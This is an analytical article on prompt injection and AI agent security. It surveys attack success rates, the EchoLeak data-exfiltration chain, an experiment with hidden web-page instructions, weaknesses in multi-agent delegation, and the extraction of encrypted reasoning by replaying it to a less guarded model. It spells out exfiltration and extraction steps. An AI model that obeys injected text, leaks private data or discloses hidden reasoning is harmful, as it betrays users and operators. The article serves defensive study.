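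### The argument that models are inherently confusable

On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns against comparing the two. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote in it that many engineers with web security experience assume the two problems are alike and so expect a similar remedy.

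David C compares the problem with older injection flaws. A database handles instructions and data differently, so a program that mixes them up contains a mistake that a parameterised query can correct. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no underlying distinction between the two for a repair to restore. Developers can train the model to prefer some text, mark other text as data, or try to detect attacks, but in his view all of these methods try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

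David C therefore proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, as Tymshare did with its compiler, but designers should assume that outside text will sometimes direct a language model, and limit what the model can do when that happens. If the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

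Capabilities do not fully protect classical programs either, as Rajani and colleagues proved. Still, a programmer can read a compiler's code, find where it confuses two sources of authority, and in principle prove that a new version does not. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, whose behavior comes from billions of numbers set in training.

The argument also supports less than its strongest wording suggests. David C writes at one point that the risk "can't be mitigated", and elsewhere that there is a good chance it will never be mitigated as fully as SQL injection. Because the boundary is missing, nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore hostile text, but that doesn't mean the model will often obey it. A model that obeyed once in a billion attempts would be safer than most software, even though it could still be confused.

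David C also expects a wave of attacks if companies build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection. He compares this to SQL injection, which became known in the 1990s, though attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Defaults improved only after about a decade of break-ins.

### How often the attacks succeed

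The main reply to David C is that training and detection keep lowering the attacks' success rate, and good evidence supports this. Anthropic reported that improved safeguards for Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser cut an attacker's success rate from 7.6% to 1.4%. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attackers who had 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its screen succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that every attack on Claude Opus 5 had failed in 129 browser scenarios. In September, Anthropic reported a test of Fable 5.1, similar to the February one, in which the attacker succeeded in two of 14 scenarios.

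The company Gray Swan runs a benchmark that compares models from different developers. It built the benchmark with the UK's AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several AI companies, using attacks from public competitions. The version in Anthropic's September document has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they tended to work on more than one model. The attacks are designed to make an agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or pay the wrong person. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the chance of success within 15 attempts was 1.0%. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

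A small rate for one attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 1%, the formula gives a 14% chance of at least one success after 15 attempts and 87% after 200. For p = 0.1%, an attacker who writes to a thousand inboxes has a 63% chance of at least one success. The benchmark result for Fable 5.1 fits the formula. Attacks succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and at that rate the formula predicts 1.05% after 15 attempts.

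However, the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and a developer's model may resist known attacks but not new ones. Anthropic warns that fixed tests can create a false sense of security. In July, The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. The September document gives 4.8% for the same model, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. The newer test also let Anthropic's safety filters pass some requests to an older model, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

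Adaptive attackers, which adjust to a model's responses, are a harder test. For agents that write code, Anthropic used Shade, Gray Swan's tool for finding attacks. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each newer model in each scenario. Anthropic also tested agents that operate a computer or a browser. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1.

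| Test | Successful attempts, without added safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade attacker | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser, attacks developed on an older model | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

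In the coding and computer tests, the safeguards are probes that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test adds a second filter that blocks dangerous-looking tool calls. Filters like these must be able to read the text, so an operator's own filter cannot check an encrypted reasoning block.

All the successful attacks behind the 56.87% figure came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the figure is weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself. Anthropic has separate filters against misuse for hacking, and Opus 4.8 answers the requests they flag, which were about 64% of those in the test. On these figures, nearly nine in ten attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded, while none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The hacking filters had therefore increased the risk from these attacks, and Anthropic says it is working on how its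 filters interact. The 2,826 requests are not a random sample, though. The filters may have diverted the attacks that looked most like hacking, and these could have been the most effective ones.

The results for Opus 5 are more informative because attacks succeeded against that model directly as well as through the older one. Without probes, the earlier Shade attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%, with the same 40 scenarios and the same number of attempts. The stronger attacker had trained for longer and on a wider range of attacks, so a success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model. In February, VentureBeat had reported that all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. In hindsight, that result reflects the ability of attackers at the time more than the safety of such models.

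The browser test's result of zero successful attacks has similar limits. The attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards. Even for attacks of this kind, zero successes in 110 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios, at the 95% confidence level.

Shade has advantages that few real attackers have. It practises on the same scenarios in which Gray Swan tests it, whereas a thief usually doesn't know how the victim's assistant works, and repeated failures might attract attention. Anthropic calls this threat model highly permissive and regards the test as a stress test rather than a forecast. That seems fair for an attack on one well-monitored company, but it is less reassuring for a product with millions of users, because an attacker can open an account and practise on the product.

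The figures fit the weaker reading of David C's argument. Training and filters have made the attacks much harder, and operators should use them, but a better attacker can undo much of the gain without changing the model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Three conditions for theft

An attacker who controls what a model does still needs something to steal and a way to get it out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

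1. The agent has access to private data.
2. The agent reads outside text that an attacker could have written.
3. The agent can send data to the outside.

An email assistant that can read and send messages meets all three conditions. Its mailbox contains private data, anyone can send mail to it, and the assistant can include that data in a reply.

Removing any one condition blocks the theft, because the attacker's text and the private data must both reach the model, and the model must be able to send the data to the attacker. If the agent has no private data, an attacker may take control of it but gains nothing secret. If it reads only what its user and operator have written, a stranger can't instruct it. If it can't send anything out, an attacker may trick it into collecting passwords but will never see them. These protections don't depend on how well the model resists hostile text, so once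 one is in place, the success rates above no longer matter for this kind of theft.

Outside text can still cause other kinds of harm when an agent can't disclose private data. It can make an agent with no way to send data out delete files or give its user a false summary, and it can make an agent without private data send spam.

The conditions are also easy to meet by accident. An operator may remove the email tool but overlook that the chat window loads images from the web. A model that chooses an image's address can write the user's data into it, and the window sends that data out when it requests the image. A link can leak data the same way once the user clicks it. Willison considers the possible ways for data to leave almost limitless.

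Outside text is nearly as hard to exclude, since it includes calendar invitations, shared documents, product reviews and web search results. If the agent keeps notes between conversations, a page it read last week may still influence it today. An operator therefore has to apply the conditions to everything that can reach the model over time, not just in a single request.

Combining tools makes the problem worse. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets users add tools from different suppliers. A user might add one tool that reads private files and another that fetches web pages, each harmless alone. Willison also describes how the official connector for the code-sharing site GitHub met all three conditions by itself. It could read public comments that anyone could post, open the user's private projects, and publish changes that others could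 see.

Willison named 17 products or tools in which researchers had found this kind of flaw between April 2023 and June 2025, among them ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. He wrote that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. He did not say whether the GitHub connector was an exception. These fixes left the model confusable but limited what it could do, which is much of what David C later advised. Users who assemble an agent from separate tools have no vendor to do this for them, and Willison advises them to avoid the combination entirely.

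### EchoLeak

One of the 17 was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions about a company's email, documents and chats. Aim Labs, a security research group, found the flaw, named it EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. In the public catalogue of software flaws it is CVE-2025-32711. The victim did not have to click on anything or even open the attacker's message. The data took the following path:

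1. An outsider sent an email to an employee, and the mail system stored it in the employee's mailbox.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched the employee's mail, files and chats for relevant material and added what it found to the model's input, including the outsider's email.
3. The model followed the instructions in the email. It took sensitive material from the rest of its input and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer.
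4. The employee's software displayed the answer and requested the image automatically, which sent the address, and the data in it, out of the company.

Every component worked roughly as designed. The mail system accepted mail from outside, Copilot retrieved only documents the employee was allowed to read, and the chat window loaded an image. Aim Labs called the general fault a "scope violation" because text from an untrusted source made the model use trusted data that the source could not access.

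Microsoft had given Copilot a filter for injected instructions, removed links to outside sites from its answers, and allowed it to load images only from approved addresses. Aim Labs got past all three defenses. The image restriction failed because one of the approved addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch other web addresses on request. The chat window was not allowed to contact the attacker's server, but the service was, and it used that permission for anyone who supplied the address. The attack therefore needed two confused deputies in Hardy's sense, the language model and the fetching service.

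Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published its findings in June. Customers did not have to install anything, and Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers. Its public advisory gives few details of the fix, so outsiders cannot tell which steps of the attack it blocks.

### Silent Egress

In EchoLeak, the data left through the assistant's answer, so a check on the answer might have caught it. An agent that can make web requests can leak data through those requests instead. Lan and colleagues at eBay measured how often this could happen while the user saw nothing unusual. They did not attack a real product, so there was no flaw for a vendor to fix.

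The researchers built an agent on their own machines around Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The agent could make web requests, and its input contained a made-up secret, such as an access key. In every run, the user asked the agent to summarize a web page. The software fetched the page and added its title, description and text to the model's input, much as chat programs show a preview of a link. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server that the researchers controlled. They judged the attack by recording what arrived at that server, not by the model's answer.

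Lan and colleagues placed the instruction in four different parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and had the secret sent whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. Data reached the server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked normal. A user would have received a reasonable summary, and a safety filter that read only the answer would have passed it. The user may not see the cause either, because a page's description is normally hidden from human readers. Some software also previews any link that appears in a conversation, even if nobody has asked for a summary.

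Sending the secret in pieces made each request less conspicuous but the attack less reliable. Data arrived in 238 of 240 runs when the model was meant to send the secret whole, and in 185 of 240 when it was meant to send it in pieces. For the split secret, Lan and colleagues report that sensitive data appeared within the first request in 26.3% of runs and within the first three in 15.8%. These figures cannot both be right, since anything in the first request is also within the first three. The error does not affect the total of 423 runs in which data arrived.

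They then tested defenses on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defense | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 20 | 20 |
| Marks around outside text | 30 | 30 |
| Warning and marks together | 17 | 17 |
| List of permitted sites | 30 | 0 |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
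| Block on words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| Block on random-looking text | 0 | 0 |

The list of permitted sites gives the clearest result. The model followed the hostile instruction in all 30 runs, but the software refused every request. This is a small example of David C's recommendation, since the defense worked even though the attacker fully controlled the model. The warning in the system prompt helped somewhat, but marking the outside text made no difference. With so few runs, the gap between 20 and 17 could easily be chance.

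The last two rows are weak evidence for the filters. Those filters examine a request after the model has written it, so they should not change how often the model tries. Yet attempts fell from 30 to 7 in one row and to none in the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when such monitoring is active, but they do not explain how it would detect the monitoring. Something else in the set-up probably changed.

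The test of the list of permitted sites was also easy, because the researchers chose an attacker's address that was plainly not on it. They acknowledge that a real attacker could go through a permitted site that has been compromised or that forwards requests elsewhere. EchoLeak worked this way. Requiring the user to approve each request has a different weakness, since few people can tell whether an unfamiliar request is a routine connection test or a theft. Lan and colleagues prefer to track which inputs influenced a tool call, much as Rajani and colleagues did for ordinary programs. This approach belongs with the architectural defenses.

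It is unclear how far the 88.1% applies to real products. Lan and colleagues call it a lower bound because their instructions to the model were simple and undisguised. But they also say the set-up favored the attacker. The secret was directly in the model's input, the system prompt contained almost nothing besides the tool format, and they tested only one small model. For a well-defended product with a current model, the figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

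They also suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable, because they use tools more reliably and follow instructions better, including an attacker's. Gray Swan's benchmark gives little support for this as a general rule, since Fable 5.1 is far more capable than Qwen2.5 7B and rarely followed the fixed attacks. The finding about visible answers should generalize better, because it depends on what the agent can do besides answering, and a stronger model could probably write a good summary more easily while carrying out another task.

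### A forged click

A third party can also direct an assistant without writing any text for it. On 20 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that Manifold Security had found a flaw that allowed this in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. It did not check whether a click came from the user, so another extension in the same browser could fake a click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. According to Constantin, the check was still missing.

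Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking, because it then read their data silently. Training the model to resist hostile text would not have helped, because the instruction it received was one of Anthropic's own. Willison's second condition is slightly too narrow to cover such cases. Private data are at risk whenever an outsider can start or steer the agent, whether through text or through another program that the agent's software trusts.

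## What happens when authority passes through several agents and services?

Copilot and Meta's support assistant each handled requests alone, but many newer systems divide the work among several agents. An agent called an orchestrator splits a task into parts and hands some of them to sub-agents, which may call services run by other companies. The last service in the chain can usually verify which program is calling it, but it may have no way to find out what the user originally asked for.

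### A read-only task that ends in a payment

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, illustrate the problem with an invented example:

1. A user authorizes an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains an outsider's text.
3. The text requests a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the restriction to reading. The restriction disappears at this step.
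5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service can verify the caller, but it cannot tell that an email prompted the payment or that the user had authorized only reading.

Nobody had to steal a credential, because the finance sub-agent's job is to make payments when the orchestrator tells it to, and this request looked like any other. Even if the operator had given the orchestrator no payment tool, the orchestrator could still have made a payment through the sub-agent.

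Restrictions get lost this way because the orchestrator's model usually writes a short description of each subtask and may leave out the limits on the original task. A more careful description would help only a little, since the sub-agent's model could still fail to follow the words "read only". The payment service needs to receive the restriction in a form that software can check.

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put such a check. Software close to the model has a lot of information about the task, but an agent may be able to call the tool by another route. A check at the service is harder to bypass, but the service can often identify only who holds the credential. In the example, only the orchestrator's software had the information that the task was to read, and only the payment service could refuse the request.

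Existing standards pass on some of the missing information. People usually use OAuth to let one program use their data in another without giving it their password. The program receives an access token, a credential unrelated to the text tokens that models process. An extension called token exchange can record in a new token who is acting for whom. But as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, recording a chain of delegation does not narrow the authority being delegated. The record could show the payment service that the sub-agent acted for the orchestrator and the orchestrator for the user, but not include any limit to reading.

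### Shared identities and forwarded tokens

The official guidance for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools, describes a confused deputy that involves no language model. The deputy is a proxy, a server that gives agents access to another company's service, such as a file store. The file store requires each user's consent before it gives a program access, and it identifies each program by an ID. Some proxies use the same fixed ID for every program that connects through them.

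According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the attack requires four conditions:

- The proxy uses a single identifier with the outside service.
- New programs can register themselves with the proxy.
- The outside service remembers a user's consent through a cookie in the browser.
- The proxy does not ask the user about each new program.

Suppose a user has approved an honest program. The file store records this as consent for the proxy, because it receives only the proxy's identifier. An attacker then registers their own program and persuades the user to click a link. The file store finds the earlier consent and doesn't ask the user again, so the attacker's program gains access to the user's files. As with Hardy's compiler, the deputy combined one party's request with another's permission.

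The guidance requires the proxy to keep its own list of the programs each user has approved, and to check it before contacting the outside service. If a program isn't on the list, the proxy must show the user the program's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the access. The proxy must also check that this address exactly matches the one the program registered. The protocol's 28 July 2026 version deprecated self-registration, but according to the guidance, proxies that still support it remain exposed. Each proxy's developer has to add the consent step, so the flaw can't be fixed centrally.

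Forwarded access tokens cause a related problem. Some MCP servers accept any token an agent's software presents, without checking which service it was issued for, and pass it on to the next service. A token for one service may then work at another. The next service may treat the request as the server's own, or treat the token as already checked. Its logs can record the wrong source for the request, and someone with a stolen token can use the server to reach the data.

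Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids this. A server must reject every token that was not issued for it, and to call another service it must use a separate token from that service's authorization system. This resembles the associated data that would have protected Alice's notes at the clinic, since a genuine credential fails when used in the wrong place.

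These rules would not have stopped the invoice payment, because they tie a token to its destination but not to the task. The sub-agent could have presented a token issued for the payment service. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reviewed the July version and found that it neither narrows authority at each handover nor records the chain between agents. Many developers may not provide even this protection. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers that found no authentication on any of them, though the figure is probably out of date.

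### The four-agent experiment

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, September 2026) tested what happens when an attacker controls an agent in the middle of a chain. The pipeline had four parts. A Supervisor, an ordinary program without a model, sent each task to a Researcher, which retrieved documents. A Validator judged whether the proposed action should go ahead, and an Executor carried it out on a sandboxed database of email records. The Researcher and Validator ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open model. Of the 60 tasks, 36 were safe and 24 unsafe.

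The Executor could apply two checks before it acted. One required a signed token that approved a single task and worked only once. The other looked up whether a written policy allowed the action on that data, whatever the Validator had decided. (Safin and colleagues call this second check a "policy oracle", but it is not an oracle in the cryptographic sense.)

They tried two attacks. In "agent hijacking", the Researcher retrieved a document that falsely claimed someone had already approved the task, and the Validator read the Researcher's summary. In "memory poisoning", a hostile routine replaced the Validator and forged its approvals. The attacker also held the secret used to sign tokens, so the forged approvals had valid signatures.

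Hijacking never led to an unsafe action, even with both checks off, because the Validator treated the false approvals as suspicious. But the Validator also blocked 59.3% of safe tasks with the checks off and 49.1% with them on. The checks cannot explain the difference, since they run after the Validator has decided. When Safin and colleagues added a model call that removed false approvals from the summary, the Validator blocked only 7.4% of safe tasks. It then approved three of 72 unsafe tasks, and the later checks stopped all three. The false approvals were conspicuous, so a subtler document might have led the Validator to approve unsafe tasks more often.

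Memory poisoning was the better test of the checks, because it removed the Validator's judgement altogether. Safin and colleagues ran it under four conditions.

| Checks before the Executor acts | Unsafe tasks carried out, of 24 |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Signed token only | 24 |
| Policy only | 0 |
| Signed token and policy | 0 |

When the attacker had the signing secret, the signed token gave no protection, while the policy contained every attempt. The token's failure follows from the set-up, since anyone who holds the secret can sign whatever they like. It is still a useful warning for designers who treat a valid signature as permission, because a signature shows that someone with the key approved an action, but not that the action is allowed. The experiment did not include an attacker without the secret, so it doesn't show that signatures are useless.

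The zeros also need some care, because the policy in this comparison copied the labels that Safin and colleagues used to grade the tasks, so it could hardly fail unless the code was faulty. They therefore repeated both attacks with both checks on, using a policy written by hand without access to the labels, and again no unsafe action got through. However, the same group wrote the tasks and both policies, and ran the four-way comparison only once.

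The handwritten policy used only the proposed action and the data it would touch, and it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. So every unsafe task could be identified without knowing who had asked for it or why. The invoice payment is harder because a policy that lets the finance sub-agent pay suppliers at a manager's request would also allow the same payment when the request comes from an email. The experiment is good evidence for per-call authorization at the end of a chain, but the check also needs to account for which request the call belongs to.

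### Tokens that lose rights at every hop

One remedy is to put the user's restriction into the credential itself. At each handover, or hop, the agent passes on a token with the same rights or fewer. Write C₀ for the set of privileges the user grants and Cₙ for the set that remains after n hops. Then

C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Cₙ,

so a privilege missing from C₀ cannot appear later. If the user in the invoice example grants only (read, inbox), no sub-agent can turn that token into permission to pay.

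Prakash's protocol, AIP, works this way. In his example, a user's software signs a token that allows searching and email, with a budget of 500 cents and a lifetime of 30 minutes. The orchestrator adds a signed block that limits the token to searching and 100 cents, then hands it to a research agent. The search service verifies every signature back to the user and refuses the call if any block grants more than the one before it. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a similar design that also checks at every hop whether someone has revoked the token.

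Prakash made 600 attempts to break the rules, 100 of each of six kinds, and AIP rejected them all. An ordinary signed token also stopped four of the six kinds. The other two, delegating more often than the token allowed and leaving out the reason for a delegation, break rules that AIP itself introduces. The rule about reasons is weak because the software checks only that the field is not empty. AIP added about 2.4 milliseconds of delay in a two-agent task that took 2.7 seconds.

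Dantuluri and Sundi have a central broker, rather than the agents, issue the narrower tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when every agent shared one broad credential. Because 8,100 is the total number of actions in their simulated system, the comparison mostly confirms that the broker enforces its rules. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind. They write that the product applies the same principles, but it uses different components, and they took their measurements on a separate test version.

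*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a similar test in a technical report on a system called cA2A, which checked 5,400 generated chains at about 0.22 milliseconds per hop. These tests are fairly good evidence that software can narrow tokens correctly and quickly. There is much less evidence from real use. Prakash ran everything on one machine and reports no production deployment.

Narrowing tokens depend on the first grant being no broader than the task, the signing keys staying secret, and the service performing every check. They also do not stop misuse within the permitted range. For long chains, a more important gap is that an agent may hold several tokens at once. Suppose the finance sub-agent holds a payment token from a manager's request to pay a supplier when the poisoned invoice task arrives with its read-only token. The sub-agent can't widen the read-only token, but it could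 pay with the manager's. Narrowing doesn't prevent this, because each token is valid and has only ever lost rights.

### Proof that an action continues the request

Gallo's proof of continuity addresses this gap. It keeps the rule that privileges can only shrink and adds a second condition. Write s₀, s₁ and so on for the steps of a task, and PoR for "proof of relationship", which means evidence that one step was caused by the one before. Gallo counts the move from step i to step i+1 as valid when

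PoR(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) and Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ.

A payment for the invoice task would have to continue the user's request, and the user never had permission to make payments. The manager's token would not authorize the payment, because it belongs to a different chain.

Gallo also argues that no check which ignores this history can solve the problem. A payment service that checks only whether the sub-agent holds payment authority must either allow both the manager's request and the poisoned one or refuse both. The only alternative to checking the history is to forbid agents to hold authority from more than one source, which Gallo considers impractical. The argument is sound, though it follows almost directly from the definitions. Gallo assumes reliable evidence of what caused a step, and obtaining that evidence is the difficult part.

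The theory assumes that nobody can forge the evidence, that the program checking it is trustworthy, and that every action passes through the check. Even then, an agent could describe a payment as its own idea and start a new chain with its own privileges. Gallo leaves detecting this to the surrounding system. That may be very hard with a language model, because an email, a user's words and the operator's instructions can all contribute to the same tool call.

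No one has yet tested the full idea in practice. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026) compares it with PIC-X, an open-source program that implements part of it, and lists what version 0.2.3 lacks. PIC-X narrows authority, but it does not observe one agent handing work to another. An approved program that obtains the right token can continue the chain, whether or not anyone gave it the task. PIC-X also does not tie tokens to particular requests and cannot revoke them. For now, the proof of relationship is just possession of a token, which the theory set out to improve on. Gallo plans signed receipts for handovers in the next phase. The documentation of the underlying library, Nitro Agility's *pic-protocol 0.2.1*, labels the library "Experimental".

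The table applies both remedies to the finance sub-agent, assuming that the payment service accepts only credentials of the kind in question.

| Attempted payment | Narrowing tokens | Proof of continuity in theory | PIC-X 0.2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the user's read-only authority | refused | refused | refused |
| With authority from the manager's request | allowed | refused | allowed |
| To a thief, after the user authorized payments without naming payees | allowed | allowed | allowed |

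Operators who need protection now should probably start by narrowing tokens, and can reduce the second risk by running a separate sub-agent with its own credentials for each request. The last row is a problem for both remedies because the user granted too much authority from the start. In *After the identity fix* (SC Media, 2026), engineer Nik Kale suggests that software outside the model sign a record of the user's request and the operation it calls for, so that a tool can refuse anything else, but users' requests are often too vague for this to work.

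Kale also proposes splitting serious actions into two steps. For example, the agent could only draft a payment, and a separate step would release it, with a person's approval if necessary. That person would have to see the payee and the amount, not just a question about whether to continue. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who face too many such requests start to approve them mechanically.

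## How did encrypted reasoning turn models into decryption oracles?

Model providers give customers an encrypted copy of the model's hidden reasoning, which customers can neither read nor change. In 2026, researchers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not tied these encrypted blocks to the customer or conversation they came from. Anyone who obtained a block could send it to the provider, whose servers decrypted it and passed the text to a model. A user could then prompt some of the less guarded models to write out the decrypted text.

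### Why providers hide reasoning and still hand it over

Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning what fails. This text is usually longer and more detailed than the answer, and it can repeat anything in the model's input, such as a password from a file the model has opened.

According to the Amazon Web Services page *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to customers, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text.

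Providers hide the reasoning mainly to hinder distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the output of a better one. Reasoning gives the competitor's model much more to imitate than an answer alone, because it shows each step the better model took. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which a small model scored 68.4% on a mathematics benchmark after training on another model's answers, and 76.0% when the training material also included the other model's reasoning, even though the experimenters had only reconstructed that reasoning approximately.

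The second reason is safety. Developers train models to leave dangerous information out of their answers, but they are wary of training the reasoning the same way, because a model might learn to disguise its reasoning from the people who monitor it. The reasoning can therefore contain harmful details that the answer omits. Panfilov and colleagues later recovered such details from a model whose visible answer was harmless.

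Providers send the encrypted reasoning to customers because many of these services are stateless, meaning the server keeps nothing between requests and the customer's software sends the whole conversation each time. Agents constantly need their earlier reasoning sent back, because each tool result reaches the model in a new request and the model has to continue where it left off. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* therefore requires customers to return the reasoning blocks unchanged while a model is using tools.

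A provider could store the reasoning, but storage costs money and some customers do not allow it. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* presents encrypted reasoning as useful for customers who cannot let the service store their conversations. The customer stores the encrypted reasoning, and only the provider has the key.

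### What the encryption protected, and what it left out

The cryptographer Matthew Green came across these blocks by accident in May 2026, when an agent he was setting up returned an error about a signature in the model's reasoning. As he recounts in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), he spent a weekend testing the blocks that OpenAI and Anthropic sent him.

Green's tests did not break the encryption itself. The blocks appeared to use authenticated encryption, and the servers rejected any block whose encrypted part he had changed. He also could not combine parts of different blocks, so an attack like Vaudenay's would fail. A thief with a copy of a block but no access to the provider's service would have learned little beyond its length.

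Green then sent blocks back unaltered but in the wrong place. The servers accepted them out of order, in a different session, and in another account's session. OpenAI's service also accepted blocks that a different model had produced, while Anthropic's models were less consistent about this. Authenticated encryption alone cannot detect that a block has been moved, as with Alice's notes at the clinic.

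Green inferred from this that each provider probably used one global key for all its customers. If every account had its own key, the server would have tried the second account's key on the first account's block and failed to decrypt it. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because a service could also hold many keys and pick the right one from a label in the block. In either case, the server did not check that the account sending a block was the one that had received it. A single key would also matter to customers who had chosen zero data retention, because the secrecy of all their reasoning would depend on it.

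A server may accept a block without the model using it, and in most of Green's tests the model showed no sign of having read it. But in one test, Green took the block from a session that had reasoned about a social security number and moved it to a new session under another account. The model there produced the same number, although nobody had mentioned it. So models could read the moved blocks, but Green could not reliably get secrets out of them. When he had told the first model to keep something from the user, the model in the new session mostly kept it secret too. He suspected that some wording would overcome this, and published partly so that someone else could look for it.

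Green had first reported the results to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them, and by the time he sent his scripts it was too late. Anthropic saw no security implications in the replays, though it considered adding a warning to its developer documentation. Green called that a fine decision on the whole, but he still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts before anyone found a serious use for them.

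Anthropic's reply looks worse now than it did in May, when nobody had shown that a stranger could extract anything of value. But Green had shown that ciphertext from one customer's account would decrypt in another's. In a system that encrypts private data, that is an access control failure even before anyone exploits it.

### A less guarded model discloses another's reasoning

Green's post led Panfilov and colleagues to look for the missing step. The European group, from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, the security company Snyk and several other organisations, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July 2026 and published its results in August.

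Providers train their most capable models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and add filters that look for such requests. Smaller, cheaper models often have weaker protections. If a provider lets a small model read a large model's encrypted reasoning blocks, an attacker can send a block to the small model and persuade it to copy out the text, without having to overcome the large model's defenses.

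The provider's servers decrypt the block, since the small model has no key. They put the reasoning into the model's input, as they would in an ordinary conversation, and the model turns it into an answer that the attacker can read. Together, the servers and the model form a decryption oracle that returns whole sentences. Panfilov and colleagues estimated that recovering 10,000 long pieces of reasoning would cost about $720 at one provider's standard prices. The large model's provider might miss the theft if it watched only the requests to that model, since the attacker would never ask that model for its reasoning.

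Three gaps contributed to this. Encrypted reasoning blocks worked outside the session that produced them, so attackers could place them in conversations they had written themselves. The blocks also worked across accounts, so attackers could use someone else's. Finally, they worked with other models, so attackers could choose the least guarded one available. This last gap was already only partial in July, because one provider prevented its other models from reading its most capable model's reasoning.

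Panfilov and colleagues checked whether the recovered text was genuine by comparing its length with that of the original, because only the providers have the original text. Providers charge for hidden reasoning by the token, so each response includes the number of reasoning tokens the model produced. The researchers gave each model 120 programming problems, recovered the reasoning and counted its tokens. In a summary on Snyk's website, they report a median ratio of recovered to original length of 1.00 for all three providers, with 82% to 89% of the texts within 5% of the original length.

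A model that was summarizing or inventing text would be unlikely to produce the right length on problem after problem, when some took a few hundred tokens and others more than ten thousand. The recovered text was also about five times as long as the summaries that customers normally see. The test is therefore evidence of close copying in most cases, but it can't confirm any particular word, because two texts of the same length can differ in wording.

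### What strangers had published without knowing it

Distillation harms the provider, but the gap between accounts also exposed customers, because many developers publish records of their agents' sessions, for example to let others check a result. These records often contain the encrypted reasoning blocks, which look like long strings of random characters.

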